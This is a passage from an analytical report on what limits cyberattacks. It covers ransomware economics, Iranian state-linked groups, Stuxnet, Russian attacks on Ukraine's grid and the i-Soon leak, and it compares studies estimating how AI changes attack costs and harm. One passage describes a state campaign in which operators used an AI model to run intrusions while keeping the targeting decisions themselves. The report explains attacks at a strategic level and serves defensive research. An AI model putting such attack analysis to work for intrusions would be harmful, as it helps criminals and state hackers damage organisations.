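If each intrusion costs $20,000, the crew can't do more than $7 million of damage for each ransom it collects and still make a profit. The need to make a profit hardly restrains the crew if the cost falls to $100. Clark thinks the cost is already close to zero for an attacker who runs an agent on stolen access to an AI model.

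A real crew could not do as much as the bottom rows show. It would have trouble finding thousands of victims able to pay $400,000, and very cheap attacks would mostly hit small, neglected servers, where the ransom and the damage are lower. Criminals would also still have to weigh the risk of prison. So the reply is convincing for professional crews, which pay for access, servers and staff, but much less so for amateurs whose agents do the work at almost no cost.

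### Attackers who want destruction

Low profits will not drive out an attacker who has another reason to attack. Pay2Key, a ransomware operation linked to the Iranian government, seems to have political as well as financial motives. Beazley Security (2026) responded to a Pay2Key attack on an American healthcare organisation in late February 2026, around the start of the war between Iran and the United States and Israel. The attackers first used a compromised administrator account, waited a week, and then encrypted the network within three hours.

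*Pay2Key Iranian-Linked Ransomware is Back, Back Again*, a joint analysis by Beazley and the ransomware specialist Halcyon, found no evidence that the attackers had stolen data, which was unusual for this group. The attackers had wiped the system logs, so a theft might have left no trace. They still left a ransom note offering to decrypt up to three files as proof. Halcyon concludes from the choice of victims and the timing that the group does not always put money ahead of destruction.

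Pay2Key does earn money, though. The security company Morphisec tracked at least 51 payments worth more than $4 million over four months in 2025, and screenshots of the group's portal later showed more than $8 million from up to 170 victims. In The Record's *Iran-linked ransomware gang targeted US healthcare org amid military conflict*, Halcyon's Cynthia Kaiser describes Pay2Key as something like a government operation "that's also making money on the side". If she is right, the group would still have its main reason to attack even if victims refused to pay.

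The group may even pay affiliates more for political harm. According to KELA's *Beyond the Regime* (2026), Pay2Key raises an affiliate's share from 70% to 80% for attacks on Iran's enemies, mainly the United States and Israel. On a $400,000 ransom, the operator would give up $40,000 to get the affiliate to choose such a victim. Halcyon describes the same change as a general raise, in which case the group may just be competing for affiliates. Either way, affiliates who work for a percentage still need victims to pay, so low payment rates could make it harder for the group to recruit.

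Other attacks only look like ransomware. KELA cites Apostle, a program that the Iranian group Agrius first used to wipe data and later converted into ransomware. In 2022, Iranian state hackers attacked the Albanian government with ransomware, possibly alongside a wiper, and KELA thinks they wanted chaos more than a ransom. The disguise hides the political motive and complicates the victim's response. *Iranian Hackers Intensify Criminal Ransomware Tactics Amid Regional War, Halcyon Finds* (Moho Amer, 2026) reports that Iranian hackers are making more use of criminal ransomware tactics. *Iran-Linked MuddyWater Poses as Ransomware Gang to Mask Espionage* (Palmer, 2026) describes the same disguise being used to cover spying. Some attackers use no disguise. In 2026 Handala, another group linked to Iran, claimed an attack that wiped 200,000 devices at Stryker, an American maker of medical equipment.

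The disguise makes these attackers hard to count. They are probably few, since Pay2Key had 170 victims over several months, while ransomware groups worldwide claim about 660 a month. But their share of the harm can be much larger than their share of attacks. The estimated damage from the JLR attack is nearly 1,500 times the average recovery cost among the organisations Sophos surveyed. The JLR estimate includes losses across the economy, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but if that attack was sabotage, one such operation did more harm than a great many ordinary ones.

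### Which harms depend on payment

| Harm | Effect of fewer victims paying |
|---|---|
| Ransoms, and the crime they finance | Falls immediately |
| Downtime and recovery costs from professional crews | Falls later, if crews attack less or quit |
| Exposure of stolen files | May rise at first as criminals publish more, then fall if data theft stops paying |
| Damage by inexperienced attackers | Falls only if they quit faster than new ones arrive |
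| Sabotage for political reasons | Little change |

Payment is a bottleneck for the harms in the first three rows, but restricting it may take months or years to help victims of those in the second and third. Action against launderers has the same delay because it also works by making crime less profitable.

For saboteurs, and for amateurs who attack at almost no cost, the main limits on harm are how well they can get into the victim's network, reach the systems the organisation depends on, and destroy the backups. Better AI hacking directly increases the damage in these cases, because an agent that wrecks twice as many servers does about twice the harm even if its operator earns nothing. Offline backups reduce recovery costs whatever the attacker wants, but they cannot keep stolen files private or make up for weeks of lost production.

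## What limits state intrusion operations

A government can pay for intrusions that never earn anything, so the payment rates and laundering fees that hold criminals back matter little to most state hackers. But someone still has to choose a target and authorise the attack, specialists have to learn how the target works, and analysts have to turn stolen files into something an official can use. Which of these steps limits an operation most depends on whether the government wants to spy, cause damage, hold access for a future conflict or steal money.

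### Permission, and people to use it

More than 40 states have publicly set up a military cyber command, but relatively few seem to carry out attacks. Max Smeets, a researcher at ETH Zurich, wrote the book *No Shortcuts* to explain why. *Building a Cyber Force Is Even Harder Than You Thought* (Smeets, 2022) summarises his argument that a cyber force needs people, exploits, tools, infrastructure and an organisation, and that people matter most. Besides hackers, the force needs "targeteers" to nominate targets and assess collateral damage, country specialists to predict how people in the target network will react, lawyers to review the plan, and support staff to register accounts and buy tools.

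A lack of permission can also limit state operations. In the Hear This Idea interview *Max Smeets on Barriers to Cyberweapons*, Smeets says that the German and Dutch commands need a parliamentary mandate and can't operate in peacetime, even to spy. That makes it hard to recruit and keep skilled people. Some units in NATO countries have never attacked a real network and can train only on cyber ranges, which limits their skills. Lending staff to a spy agency gives them some experience, but blurring the line between military operations and espionage increases the risk of exposure, according to an American University review of Smeets's book.

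Smeets sees far fewer legal and organisational constraints on Russian units, which have also had years of practice against real targets. Authorisation therefore seems to limit how many operations some democracies can run, but to be only a minor constraint in Russia. The evidence is thin, because a command with no known attacks may have carried some out in secret, and Smeets does not know how Russian officials approve operations.

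Legal rules also push Western commands towards harder operations. Smeets thinks someone who has taken one hacking course can carry out an attack if the target, timing and effect don't much matter. Producing a specific effect at a specific time is far harder, and Western commanders usually have to do that and also argue beforehand that nobody else will be harmed.

### Exploits and knowledge of the target

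Smeets thinks zero-days (exploits for flaws that the software's maker doesn't know about) are overrated. He cites Rob Joyce, who ran the hacking unit of the US National Security Agency (NSA) and said that persistence and focus will get an attacker into any large network without zero-days. Known flaws can stay useful to attackers for a long time. For example, makers of industrial control systems take 150 days on average to release a fix, and operators take more time to install it.

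Two of the most destructive attacks on record, North Korea's WannaCry and Russia's NotPetya in 2017, complicate this view because they spread around the world with the help of tools leaked from American intelligence. Smeets agrees that the damage would probably have been smaller without the leak. A powerful exploit can therefore be a bottleneck in the marginal sense for attackers who want to hit as many machines as possible, even if most operations don't need one.

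Knowledge of a particular target is harder to buy. According to Smeets, the British agency GCHQ keeps a database of computers used by engineers and administrators who run networks around the world, because their accounts give access to so many systems. GCHQ broke into the Belgian telephone company Belgacom in stages during 2010 and 2011, eventually reaching the core of the company's networks.

#### What Stuxnet cost

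The best-studied example is Stuxnet, malware that damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz and came to light in 2010. Researchers generally attribute it to the United States and Israel. The attackers built a replica of part of the plant to test their code, using centrifuges that had belonged to Libya. A Dutch mole posing as a mechanic collected intelligence inside the Natanz plant.

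Rebecca Slayton of Cornell University compared the costs of cyber attack and defence in the Belfer Center's *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (2017). She found that intelligence was the main expense. Much of what engineers know about running an industrial plant is unwritten, so hackers can't steal it from a computer, and spies on the ground are expensive and at risk. Most of the cost of both attack and defence was skilled labour rather than technology. Slayton estimated that Stuxnet very likely cost the attackers much more than it cost Iran, and that it delayed Iran's nuclear programme by less than three months.

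The cost probably didn't matter much to the governments involved, since Slayton estimates that the benefits each side perceived were about a hundred times the costs. Intelligence was the bottleneck in terms of cost, but a larger budget could overcome it. Jon Lindsay argued from the Stuxnet case in a 2013 article that cyber weapons slightly strengthen powerful states against weak ones. If he is right, a poor state can't easily copy such an operation just by acquiring good malware.

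Dollar estimates of what state operations cost are unreliable. Cluley's *Stuxnet* discusses a disputed claim that the malware cost a billion dollars to develop, while a reader's comment below the article quotes the security researcher Costin Raiu, who put the figure at $20 million. Some of the difference may come from counting different things, since the code was a small part of an operation that included a mole and a replica plant. Rodriguez and colleagues had experts price Stuxnet and other attacks by imagining a Google security expert of median skill repeating the work, a method better suited to pricing the programming than the spying.

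Valeriano (2017), in *Offending and Defending in Cyberspace*, objects to drawing general conclusions from Stuxnet, which he calls a likely outlier. He finds Slayton's attention to talent and skill more useful and wants researchers to study them across many cases. Slayton (2017), in *Author’s Response to Article Review 83*, replied that skill was already her focus and that it can't be separated from the technology people apply it to.

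Ralph Langner, an industrial-security specialist who analyzed Stuxnet, disagrees with Slayton about who could carry out a similar attack. His *To Kill a Centrifuge*, first published in 2013, argues that attacks on physical equipment do not require a nation state's resources. Langner estimated that more than half of Stuxnet's development cost went toward hiding the attack. An attacker who doesn't mind discovery could skip much of that work, and could choose an ordinary factory over a guarded nuclear plant. The two disagree partly because Slayton is describing precise, covert sabotage of one well-protected site, while Langner is describing a copycat who accepts a cruder result.

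### The attacks on Ukraine's power grid

Lennart Maschmeyer, in *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), offers a theory of why even experienced state hackers achieve less than people expect. Hackers depend on systems that someone else designed and controls, and the victim can usually end the operation by discovering it. They therefore face a trade-off between three things:

- speed, the time from starting an operation to producing an effect
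- intensity, how severe the effect is and how many targets it reaches
- control over the target system and over what happens to it

Working faster leaves less time to study the target, so hackers make more mistakes. Causing a larger effect requires wider or deeper access, which makes discovery more likely. Tighter control takes time and usually means limiting how far the attack spreads. Maschmeyer tested this theory on five Russian operations against Ukraine, using forensic reports and interviews in Kyiv. He attributes the last four to Sandworm, a unit of Russian military intelligence.

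| Operation | Preparation | Effect | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election commission, 2014 | 3 months | Computers down for up to 20 hours | Staff restored them from backups before the vote |
| Power grid, 2015 | 19 months | 230,000 people without power, for up to 6 hours | Operators switched to manual control |
| Power grid, 2016 | 31 months | Part of Kyiv without power for 75 minutes | The most destructive function failed |
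| NotPetya, 2017 | 6 months | About 500,000 computers disabled in Ukraine | It spread to 65 countries, including Russia |
| BadRabbit, 2017 | 12 months | About 200 targets | Most of the victims were in Russia |

The first attack on Ukraine's power grid began in May 2014 with emails to staff at energy companies. About five months later, the hacking group Sandworm was exploiting a flaw in the software that operators use to control equipment. It needed another 14 months to learn how to cause a blackout. On December 23, 2015, its hackers manually disconnected about 30 substations, flooded the companies' phone lines and tried to delete the data that operators needed to recover. The electricity lost in the blackout equaled about 0.015% of Ukraine's daily consumption.

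Judging roughly from these dates, the operation would still have taken 14 months if AI had made the first stage instantaneous, and 12 if AI had instead halved the time needed to learn the grid. Faster learning would also have left less time for anyone to discover the intrusion. All the affected companies had in fact noticed it months earlier and done nothing, which is why Maschmeyer credits luck more than stealth.

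The second attack was more ambitious. Its malware could operate the equipment automatically and, in theory, disable the relays that protect it from lasting damage. But the hackers overlooked that the control system reversed the order of network addresses, so their commands never reached the relays. Smeets uses this attack to show what hackers can achieve with a known flaw, because the relay function relied on one, but according to Maschmeyer that function failed.

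NotPetya was both quick and enormously damaging, costing Ukraine roughly 0.5% of its gross domestic product in 2017, but Maschmeyer argues that it still fits the trilemma because Sandworm lost control of it. The malware reached Russia's own state oil company, and the United States responded with sanctions and indictments. Smeets is less sure that the spread was an accident, and told the podcast Hear This Idea that the attackers must have realised it would go far beyond Ukraine. If Russia knew and didn't care, it gave up control that it didn't value, and the trilemma would restrain it much less than it would restrain a state worried about bystanders.

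The timings are also weaker evidence than they look. Maschmeyer measures both grid attacks from the same emails in 2014, so the 31 months for the second attack include the 19 months before the first blackout. The second attack took only 12 more months, though it was more ambitious. Sandworm cut power in Ukraine again in October 2022, and Mandiant judged that it might have developed the industrial part of that attack in as little as two months. The group had evidently become faster with practice. Maschmeyer's trade-off assumes all else is equal, so a more skilled group can improve on all three measures at once, and a group with better AI might do the same.

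In *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's "Subversion Trilemma"*, Jason Healey (2022) of Columbia University disputes the conclusion that state intrusion operations have limited use, arguing that it ignores several key factors. Maschmeyer (2022), in *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond*, accepts that states can use hacking in many situations but maintains that it works less well the more important and urgent the goal is. This limit least affects spy agencies that can take whatever information they find, with no deadline.

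### Hackers for hire at i-Soon

In February 2024, someone posted internal files from i-Soon, a Shanghai company that broke into networks for China's police, intelligence services and military. The files, which include contracts, sales material and staff chats, give a rare view of state hacking as a business.

Its prices were low. According to the US Justice Department, which charged eight of the company's employees in March 2025, the company asked between $10,000 and $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into. In the leaked files, data from Vietnam's economy ministry was priced at about $55,000. Associated Press reporters found in the files that ordinary staff earned roughly $1,000 a month on average. The $10,000 for the cheapest inbox would therefore cover one employee's pay for about ten months, although it also had to cover managers, sales and failed attempts.

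The Chinese contractor i-Soon had to work to find customers. The Justice Department says it dealt with at least 43 bureaus of China's intelligence and police ministries across 31 provinces and cities. Its executives courted officials over dinners and drinks and competed with other contractors, including Chengdu 404, which sued i-Soon over a software contract. i-Soon sometimes hacked targets on its own initiative and then tried to sell what it had taken.

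Agencies usually decide what they want to know before a break-in, but the Chinese contractor i-Soon often stole data first and then looked for a buyer. A lack of paying customers often limited its throughput, and cheaper break-ins would have left it with more unsold data. I-Soon may not be typical, because a struggling contractor that sells to provincial police has different problems from a unit seeking a foreign government's secrets. But the i-Soon leak suggests that China could buy a lot of routine hacking for modest salaries.

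### Shared relays and years of access

Spies need to hide where their traffic comes from. According to Smeets, Russia's Fancy Bear spent more than $95,000, a small sum for a government, on the infrastructure it used against people involved in the 2016 US presidential election. Some states also hijack legitimate servers to use in later operations.

Many Chinese groups now share relay networks of rented servers and hijacked home routers or cameras. Mandiant reported in May 2024 that contractors often run these networks and that several spy groups may use the same one. This makes defenders' work harder. A hostile address may belong to an ordinary household near the victim, and it may stay in the network for as little as 31 days, so blocklists soon go out of date. Defenders also can no longer conclude that two intrusions from the same address were the work of the same group.

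Spies who use other people's relays don't have to build their own, but they depend on whoever runs them. In September 2024, the FBI announced that it had taken over a network of more than 200,000 devices run by a Chinese company, Integrity Technology Group. A takeover like that can disrupt every group using the network at once. But a government can pay for a replacement, and consumers keep buying insecure routers, so relays are more of a running cost than a limit on the number of operations.

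Keeping access for years is harder. In February 2024, American agencies warned that a Chinese group, Volt Typhoon, had been inside some US infrastructure networks for at least five years, and judged that it was preparing to disrupt them in a crisis. In the simple detection model from the section on persistence, an intruder has an even chance of lasting five years if the daily risk of discovery is about 0.04%, a fifteenth of the daily risk for the median espionage case.

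Volt Typhoon kept its risk of detection low by using stolen accounts and the tools already installed on its victims' machines. It also had little reason to copy out large amounts of data, which can expose an intrusion. Most of this takes discipline more than clever code. Operators have to check that the access still works after every change to the network, for years, without otherwise using it.

### Reading what has been stolen

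State hackers can steal more data than their agencies can analyze. The i-Soon files list 95 gigabytes of Indian immigration records and three terabytes of call logs from a South Korean phone company. In a hypothetical case where an agency steals 1,000 gigabytes a month but can examine only 10, stealing twice as much would not increase the amount it examines, while doubling its capacity for analysis would let it examine 10 more. Those additional 10 gigabytes would probably be less valuable than the first 10, since analysts start with what looks most valuable.

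State hackers, like extortionists, have to search through the data they steal, but on a larger scale. Extortionists already use AI for this, and Smeets told the podcast Hear This Idea that it is where AI has helped criminals most, though he admits that this is difficult to prove. In November 2025, Google described an attempt by the Iranian group APT42 to build an agent that would turn plain-language questions into database searches. The agent was meant to link phone numbers to their owners, follow a person's travel and list people with something in common. Google does not show that it produced useful intelligence, but the attempt suggests that APT42 lacked an adequate way to search its data.

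Earlier reports describe more ordinary help. In February 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI found groups linked to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea using language models to translate documents, research targets and fix code. Google reported in January 2025 that state hackers using its Gemini models worked more productively but had not developed new abilities. Models have improved a lot since then, so these findings are a minimum estimate of how much they help state hackers now. The companies also see only what happens on their own services, and a spy agency can run an open-weight model on its own computers.

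In the Chinese state campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, people kept these decisions:

- which organisations to target
- whether to move from reconnaissance to exploitation
- whether to use stolen passwords to go further into a network
- what data to take and keep

Three of these decisions concern how much risk to accept, and the first and last also depend on what the government wants to know. The operators may have kept them because the model chose badly, or because a superior wanted a person to answer for the result. Better models would remove the first reason but not the second. Approving a step can take only minutes, so human approval need not slow a campaign much if one officer can give it. A government that requires lawyers and a minister to review every target would gain far less speed from automation.

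When a spy agency already has plenty of access, as i-Soon's customers did, AI probably helps more with analysis than with the break-in. An agency trying to get into a single well-defended ministry still has to break in before it has anything to analyze. AI analysis also adds work, because someone has to check an answer before acting on it. Nobody outside the agencies has measured either effect.

### A different bottleneck for each aim

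Smythe, in *Cult of the Cyber Offensive*, argues that American officers overestimate the attacker's advantage because they equate spying and brief disruption with degrading a system, which takes skills that favour the defender. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) finds that scholars lean towards the view that attackers have the advantage but haven't reached a consensus. Distinguishing spying and brief disruption from degrading a system resolves part of the disagreement.

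| Aim | Likely bottleneck | What AI could ease |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Analysts' time, or access to the best-protected targets | Translation, searching and sorting, as well as the break-in |
| Precise sabotage | Knowledge of the physical process, and testing | Reading manuals and finding errors in code |
| Indiscriminate destruction | Willingness to harm bystanders | Building and spreading malware |
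| Positioning for later attack | Staying hidden, and a political decision to strike | Maintaining access to many networks |
| Theft for revenue | Finding large sums, then cashing out | Research on targets, deception and the break-in |

Sabotage has two rows because precise attacks and crude destruction have very different limits. A coding model might well have caught the reversed addresses that spoiled the 2016 grid attack. The Natanz attack required knowledge that the engineers there never wrote down and centrifuges to practise on, which a model would have been less able to supply. Crude destruction requires neither, and early in its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia used a succession of simple, disposable wipers. AI makes such tools easier to produce, and the main remaining limit is whether a government will accept the consequences.

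States often gain access to an adversary's networks in preparation for an attack that their leaders may never order. After Stuxnet, the United States prepared a plan called Nitro Zeus to attack infrastructure across Iran if nuclear talks failed, but never carried it out. More access would have given American leaders more options, but it would not have made them more willing to attack. It would also have given Iran more chances to discover the plan.

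North Korea steals for revenue, so among states its economics are closest to those of criminals, although it can wait longer than they can to launder the proceeds. Its WannaCry attack disrupted hospitals in Britain and organisations around the world but earned very little, partly because the hackers had built it badly. They earned far more by stealing directly from cryptocurrency exchanges, where one intrusion can bring in over a billion dollars without any victim having to agree to pay.

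## Studies that estimate which steps matter most

Forum prices and leaked records usually cover only one part of an operation, so it is hard to compare steps. Two research groups have tried to compare them directly. Google DeepMind asked security experts what each phase of some famous attacks would cost to repeat. SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, estimated how much harm attackers do in a year and how AI might change each number used in the estimate.

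### Thirteen attacks, priced phase by phase

For their cost survey, Rodriguez and colleagues chose thirteen attacks since 2010 that caused or could have caused catastrophic loss of life or great economic damage, or that were major espionage operations. Two hit physical infrastructure (Stuxnet and the 2015 blackout in Ukraine). Three were destructive or ransomware attacks (WannaCry, NotPetya and the 2021 attack on Ireland's health service). The rest were four espionage operations and four large data breaches, including the 2017 breach at the credit agency Equifax.

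Ten offensive security experts at Google each assessed two attacks. They read a detailed account of what the attackers had done in each of the attack chain's seven stages, then estimated the working days and direct expenses needed to repeat it. They had to assume that a Google security expert of median skill would do the work without AI. For seven attacks, two experts each made an estimate and could revise it after seeing the other's reasoning. For the other six, one expert made an estimate and a second reviewed it.

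Rodriguez and colleagues converted the working days into dollars using a salary of $500,000 a year. The table shows the number of attacks in which each phase reached their 10% threshold for a bottleneck.

| Phase | Attacks where it was a bottleneck | Average share of resources | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaponization | 9 | 35.9% | $206,700 |
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19.2% | $44,800 |
| Actions on objectives | 5 | 17.6% (11.0% without SolarWinds) | $525,000 ($16,500 without SolarWinds) |
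| Exploitation | 4 | 9.8% | $19,300 |
| Delivery | 4 | 8.3% | $15,800 |
| Command and control | 3 | 6.4% | $17,300 |
| Installation | 2 | 3.2% | $8,300 |

The paper describes its averages as covering only the attacks where a phase was a bottleneck. That can't be right for the percentages, because a phase that takes up at least 10% of every attack in a group can't average 3.2% across the group. The percentages also add up to about 100%, as averages over all thirteen attacks would.

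If the 36% average covers all thirteen attacks, weaponization must have averaged between 47% and 52% of the cost in the nine where it was a bottleneck, because it took less than 10% in each of the other four. In that case, making weaponization free would let the same budget pay for about twice as many attacks like those nine, compared with 1.56 times as many in the first section's example.

The results also depend heavily on one attack, the SolarWinds operation of 2020, in which spies reached their victims through tampered updates to widely used network-management software. Excluding it from the data cuts the average cost of actions on objectives from $525,000 to $16,500. The two percentages imply that this phase took about 97% of the operation's resources. With only thirteen attacks and at most two estimates of each, the ranking of phases below weaponization is not very reliable. Among the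 data breaches, the bottlenecks were spread more evenly across the phases.

### What the survey leaves out

Because the survey follows the attack chain, the experts gave no estimates for recruiting a crew, negotiating with a victim or laundering a ransom. Of the thirteen attacks, only the one on Ireland's health service was a conventional ransomware operation. A study of these cases can rank the technical steps, but it can't show whether together they matter more than getting paid.

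The survey also over-represents attacks that needed extensive preparation. All thirteen are famous because they did or threatened exceptional damage, and several used custom malware or previously unknown flaws. A crew that logs in to a small manufacturer's network with a stolen password has much less to build. The survey also leaves out failed attempts, which use up a criminal's resources too.

Repeating an attack is easier than inventing it. The experts started with a description of what had worked, which the original attackers had to find out for themselves. Slayton's study of Stuxnet identified intelligence about the target as central to the cost, and the description would already contain much of that intelligence.

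The salary also affects the percentages when attackers buy some of what they need. If every phase consists only of labour, a lower salary shrinks all of them equally and the percentages stay the same. But if an attack takes $200,000 of a Google expert's time and $10,000 of purchased servers and access, purchases are about 5% of the cost. At the roughly $22,000 a year that one Conti manager's staff earned on average, the same labour would cost about $9,000, and purchases would be more than half. Skilled affiliates earn far more than Conti's office staff did, so the real share for most crews lies in between.

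### SaferAI's nine risk models

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, start from harm instead of cost. For each kind of attack they calculate

annual harm = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × chance of success × damage per successful attack.

The study models nine kinds of attack, from invoice redirection by amateurs to the theft of weapons designs by a leading state's spies. The others are data theft, access brokering, denial-of-service attacks, ransomware against small and large companies, and sabotage of small and large electricity networks. In each model, the overall chance of success is the product of the estimated chances of completing each necessary MITRE ATT&CK tactic, assuming the previous one succeeded.

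The baseline figures describe attackers who get no real benefit from AI. To estimate uplift, the researchers linked AI scores on two benchmarks to each number in the formula. Cybench consists of capture-the-flag tasks, ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve them. BountyBench uses real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. Experts saw a task and estimated, for example, how many groups would carry out this kind of attack if they had an AI that could solve that task and all easier ones.

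The experts made their estimates in a Delphi study, in which people estimate separately, discuss their estimates and then revise them alone. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts and nine took part. Each had to make 50 estimates for a single model, so the researchers used people only for the model of ransomware against small companies. For the other eight models, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five experts with different backgrounds, such as a malware analyst and a network defender. One human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

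Finally, a computer drew random values from each expert's ranges and multiplied them, repeating this many thousands of times to produce a distribution of possible annual harm.

### The ransomware model in numbers

The human experts examined a model of teams of about ten people who work as affiliates. These teams break in through known flaws in internet-facing software, and they steal and encrypt the files of companies with 75 to 250 employees.

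Murray and colleagues estimate the number of such teams by starting from an assumed 700 affiliates worldwide, 200 of which they count as ten-person teams. They assume that 40% of those teams attack companies of this size, that 40% of those both steal and encrypt data, and that 29% of those get in through software flaws. That leaves about ten teams, with a plausible range of one to 40.

The study estimates 200 attempts a year, based on three rough figures and giving most weight to staff time, which would allow about 150. The number of past victims suggested 350, and a team that wanted a ransom every month to keep up morale would need 400.

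Reconnaissance and preparing tools count as certain to succeed, because a team that failed at them would never start. The other steps have these baseline chances:

| Step | Chance of success | Most that perfecting it could multiply harm |
|---|---|---|
| Getting in | 60% | 1.67 |
| Running malicious code | 50% | 2.00 |
| Gaining higher permissions | 70% | 1.43 |
| Exploring the network | 85% | 1.18 |
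| Moving to other machines | 65% | 1.54 |
| Collecting files | 90% | 1.11 |
| Keeping contact with the malware | 90% | 1.11 |
| Copying files out | 85% | 1.18 |
| Encrypting files and blocking recovery | 80% | 1.25 |

The chances of success at the nine steps multiply to 6.4%. The last column is one divided by each chance. Running malicious code has the most room for improvement, but a tool that never failed at it would only double the harm. Perfecting all nine steps would multiply the harm by almost 16, a limit that doesn't apply to increasing the number of teams or attempts.

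A successful attack does about $815,000 of damage. Recovery costs $650,000, and the ransom adds an average of $165,000, since 30% of victims pay about $550,000. Rounding the damage to $0.8 million, the annual harm is

10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million = about $102 million.

In SaferAI's model, recovery makes up 80% of the damage, so the victim's decision to pay has little effect on total harm. If the payment rate fell from 30% to 20%, the teams' income would fall by a third but the harm by only 7%. The earlier examples, where this decision matters most, measure profit rather than harm.

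The result also assumes that the teams would carry on as before after losing a third of their income. A reader of *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a post about these models on the forum LessWrong, asked whether attacks would surge if they became very profitable, and whether defenders losing a lot of money would protect themselves better. One of the modellers agreed and acknowledged that treating the parameters as independent was a limitation.

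### What the experts expected from AI

The simulated experts also made estimates for the ransomware model, and Murray and colleagues publish those estimates. The table compares the baseline with the most likely values for an AI that can solve every task in the two benchmarks.

| Factor | Baseline | With AI that solves every task |
|---|---|---|
| Teams | 10 | 18 |
| Attempts per team per year | 200 | 250 |
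| Getting in | 60% | 77% |
| Running malicious code | 50% | 60% |
| Gaining higher permissions | 70% | 82% |
| Moving to other machines | 65% | 71% |
| Encrypting files and blocking recovery | 80% | 84% |
| Victims who pay | 30% | 30% |
| Recovery cost | $650,000 | $761,000 |

If the remaining steps stay the same, the chance of success roughly doubles, from 6.4% to about 13%. The number of teams grows by 77%, attempts by 25% and damage by 16%. Multiplying these increases gives about five times the baseline harm. This is only a rough guide, because the most likely values of skewed distributions can't properly be multiplied, but it shows how several modest increases combine into a large one.

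The human experts expected much larger increases in harm than the simulated experts did, sometimes more than ten times as large. The two groups' estimates of the chance of success at each step differed by less than 6% on average. They disagreed more about quantities such as the number of teams, for which the simulated experts' estimates were up to 70% lower.

The human experts also disagreed more about quantities than about probabilities, and the gap grew as the benchmark tasks got harder. This is partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, while a number of attackers has no such limit. But the experts also disagreed about what holds newcomers back. Some argued that the hardest part of becoming a ransomware affiliate isn't technical, and noted that LockBit had asked for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others thought newcomers could work alone using old ransomware code that anyone can download.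 The reply was that victims are less likely to take a threat seriously when it comes from a group without a known name and leak site.

AI could save a team a great deal of time on finding flaws and writing exploits, but the team might not want to use that time to attempt more attacks if doing so would draw the attention of police.

The chance of getting paid was one of the most disputed probabilities. The researchers had linked it to Cybench, a benchmark of security puzzles, because some of the tasks involve cryptography and strong encryption might help an extortionist. Several experts found it hard to infer anything about negotiation from a security puzzle. The researchers concede that neither benchmark is ideal for this step and that the size of a ransom probably has little to do with either.

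### Results across the nine scenarios

With the AI available in late 2025, estimated harm rose above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. Amateur phishing had the largest increase, which the simulated experts attributed to AI helping to write personalised emails and research victims. Estimated harm rose further when they assumed an AI that could solve every task. Models have improved a lot since the study, so this second assumption is probably closer to what attackers could use today.

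The two exceptions were ransomware against large companies and state espionage, where estimated harm fell. The simulated experts said that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or get in their way. But part of the fall came from how they stated their uncertainty. The researchers calculate an average from the lowest value, the most likely value and the highest as

average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest)/6.

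If the most likely number of teams is 10 and the range runs from 1 to 40, the average is 13.5. If an expert keeps the 10 but narrows the range to between 5 and 15, the average falls to 10. The simulated experts often narrowed lopsided ranges like this, which reduced the estimated harm even when their best guess hardly changed.

The number of actors, the chance of success and the damage per attack each mattered most in some scenarios and little in others. The number of attempts per actor was never the main cause of a change. The simulated experts gave mostly non-technical reasons for this, including the risk of attracting police and a lack of infrastructure. Among the ATT&CK tactics, the largest gains came in running malicious code, gaining initial access and causing the final damage.

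These comparisons rest mainly on one language model playing different roles, so they are better evidence of what such a model rates as plausible than of how attackers behave. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. Other risk models have similar problems. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, estimates how AI could help attackers develop worms like WannaCry and NotPetya, but GovAI warns that its estimates are highly uncertain because the sample was small and the evidence fragmentary.

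### Where costs, judgement and prices conflict

The two studies and the market evidence from earlier sections answer different questions.

| Evidence | Question it answers | Steps it points to |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's cost survey | What would a skilled employee need to repeat a famous attack from scratch? | Weaponization and reconnaissance |
| SaferAI's risk models | How much would harm change if AI improved each part of an attack? | No single one |
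| Prices and leaked records | What do criminals pay for, and where do they fail? | Getting paid, keeping partners, and access to well-defended victims |

**Malware and exploits.** In the cost survey, weaponization takes the largest average share of resources and costs $206,700 on average. A ransomware affiliate pays far less than that in advance, because the operator has already written the malware. Spread over 200 victims, $206,700 comes to about $1,000 each. The survey is therefore a better guide to what stops a newcomer from building everything alone than to what an established crew pays for one more attack, which is better estimated from market prices.

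However, the affiliate does pay the operator later, through a share of any ransom. If a quarter of victims pay $400,000 and the operator keeps 20%, the operator's cut averages $20,000 per intrusion, as much as the hypothetical crew spends on the entire attack. That money also buys a payment portal and a known brand, so it isn't a measure of what the malware alone is worth.

**Becoming an affiliate.** LockBit's records conflict with the view of the experts who saw entry as the hardest barrier. Many people joined LockBit, but fewer than half of them apparently received a ransom. The experts may have been thinking of stricter groups, or of the kind of partnership that gives an affiliate access to good victims. In either case, the number of affiliates is a poor measure of the number of capable attackers.

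SaferAI's baseline also fits LockBit's record badly. It has a team making 200 attempts a year, each with a 6.4% chance of success. If the attempts were independent, the team would have about a two-in-a-million chance of failing every time, yet 75 of LockBit's 194 affiliates never reached a negotiation. Many of those 75 were probably beginners or barely active, whereas the baseline describes established teams. The baseline may also assume too many attempts.

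The historical figure of 350 attempts is based on dividing LockBit's victims by its affiliates, which gives about three successful attacks per affiliate per year. The researchers supported this rate with court cases against individual affiliates, treated it as a rate per person, and multiplied it by ten for a ten-person team. But elsewhere they define an affiliate as the whole team. If LockBit's affiliates were mostly teams, the historical figure would be about 35 attempts. Using 35 instead of 200 would cut the annual harm from $102 million to about $18 million, a larger change than perfecting any one technical step would make.

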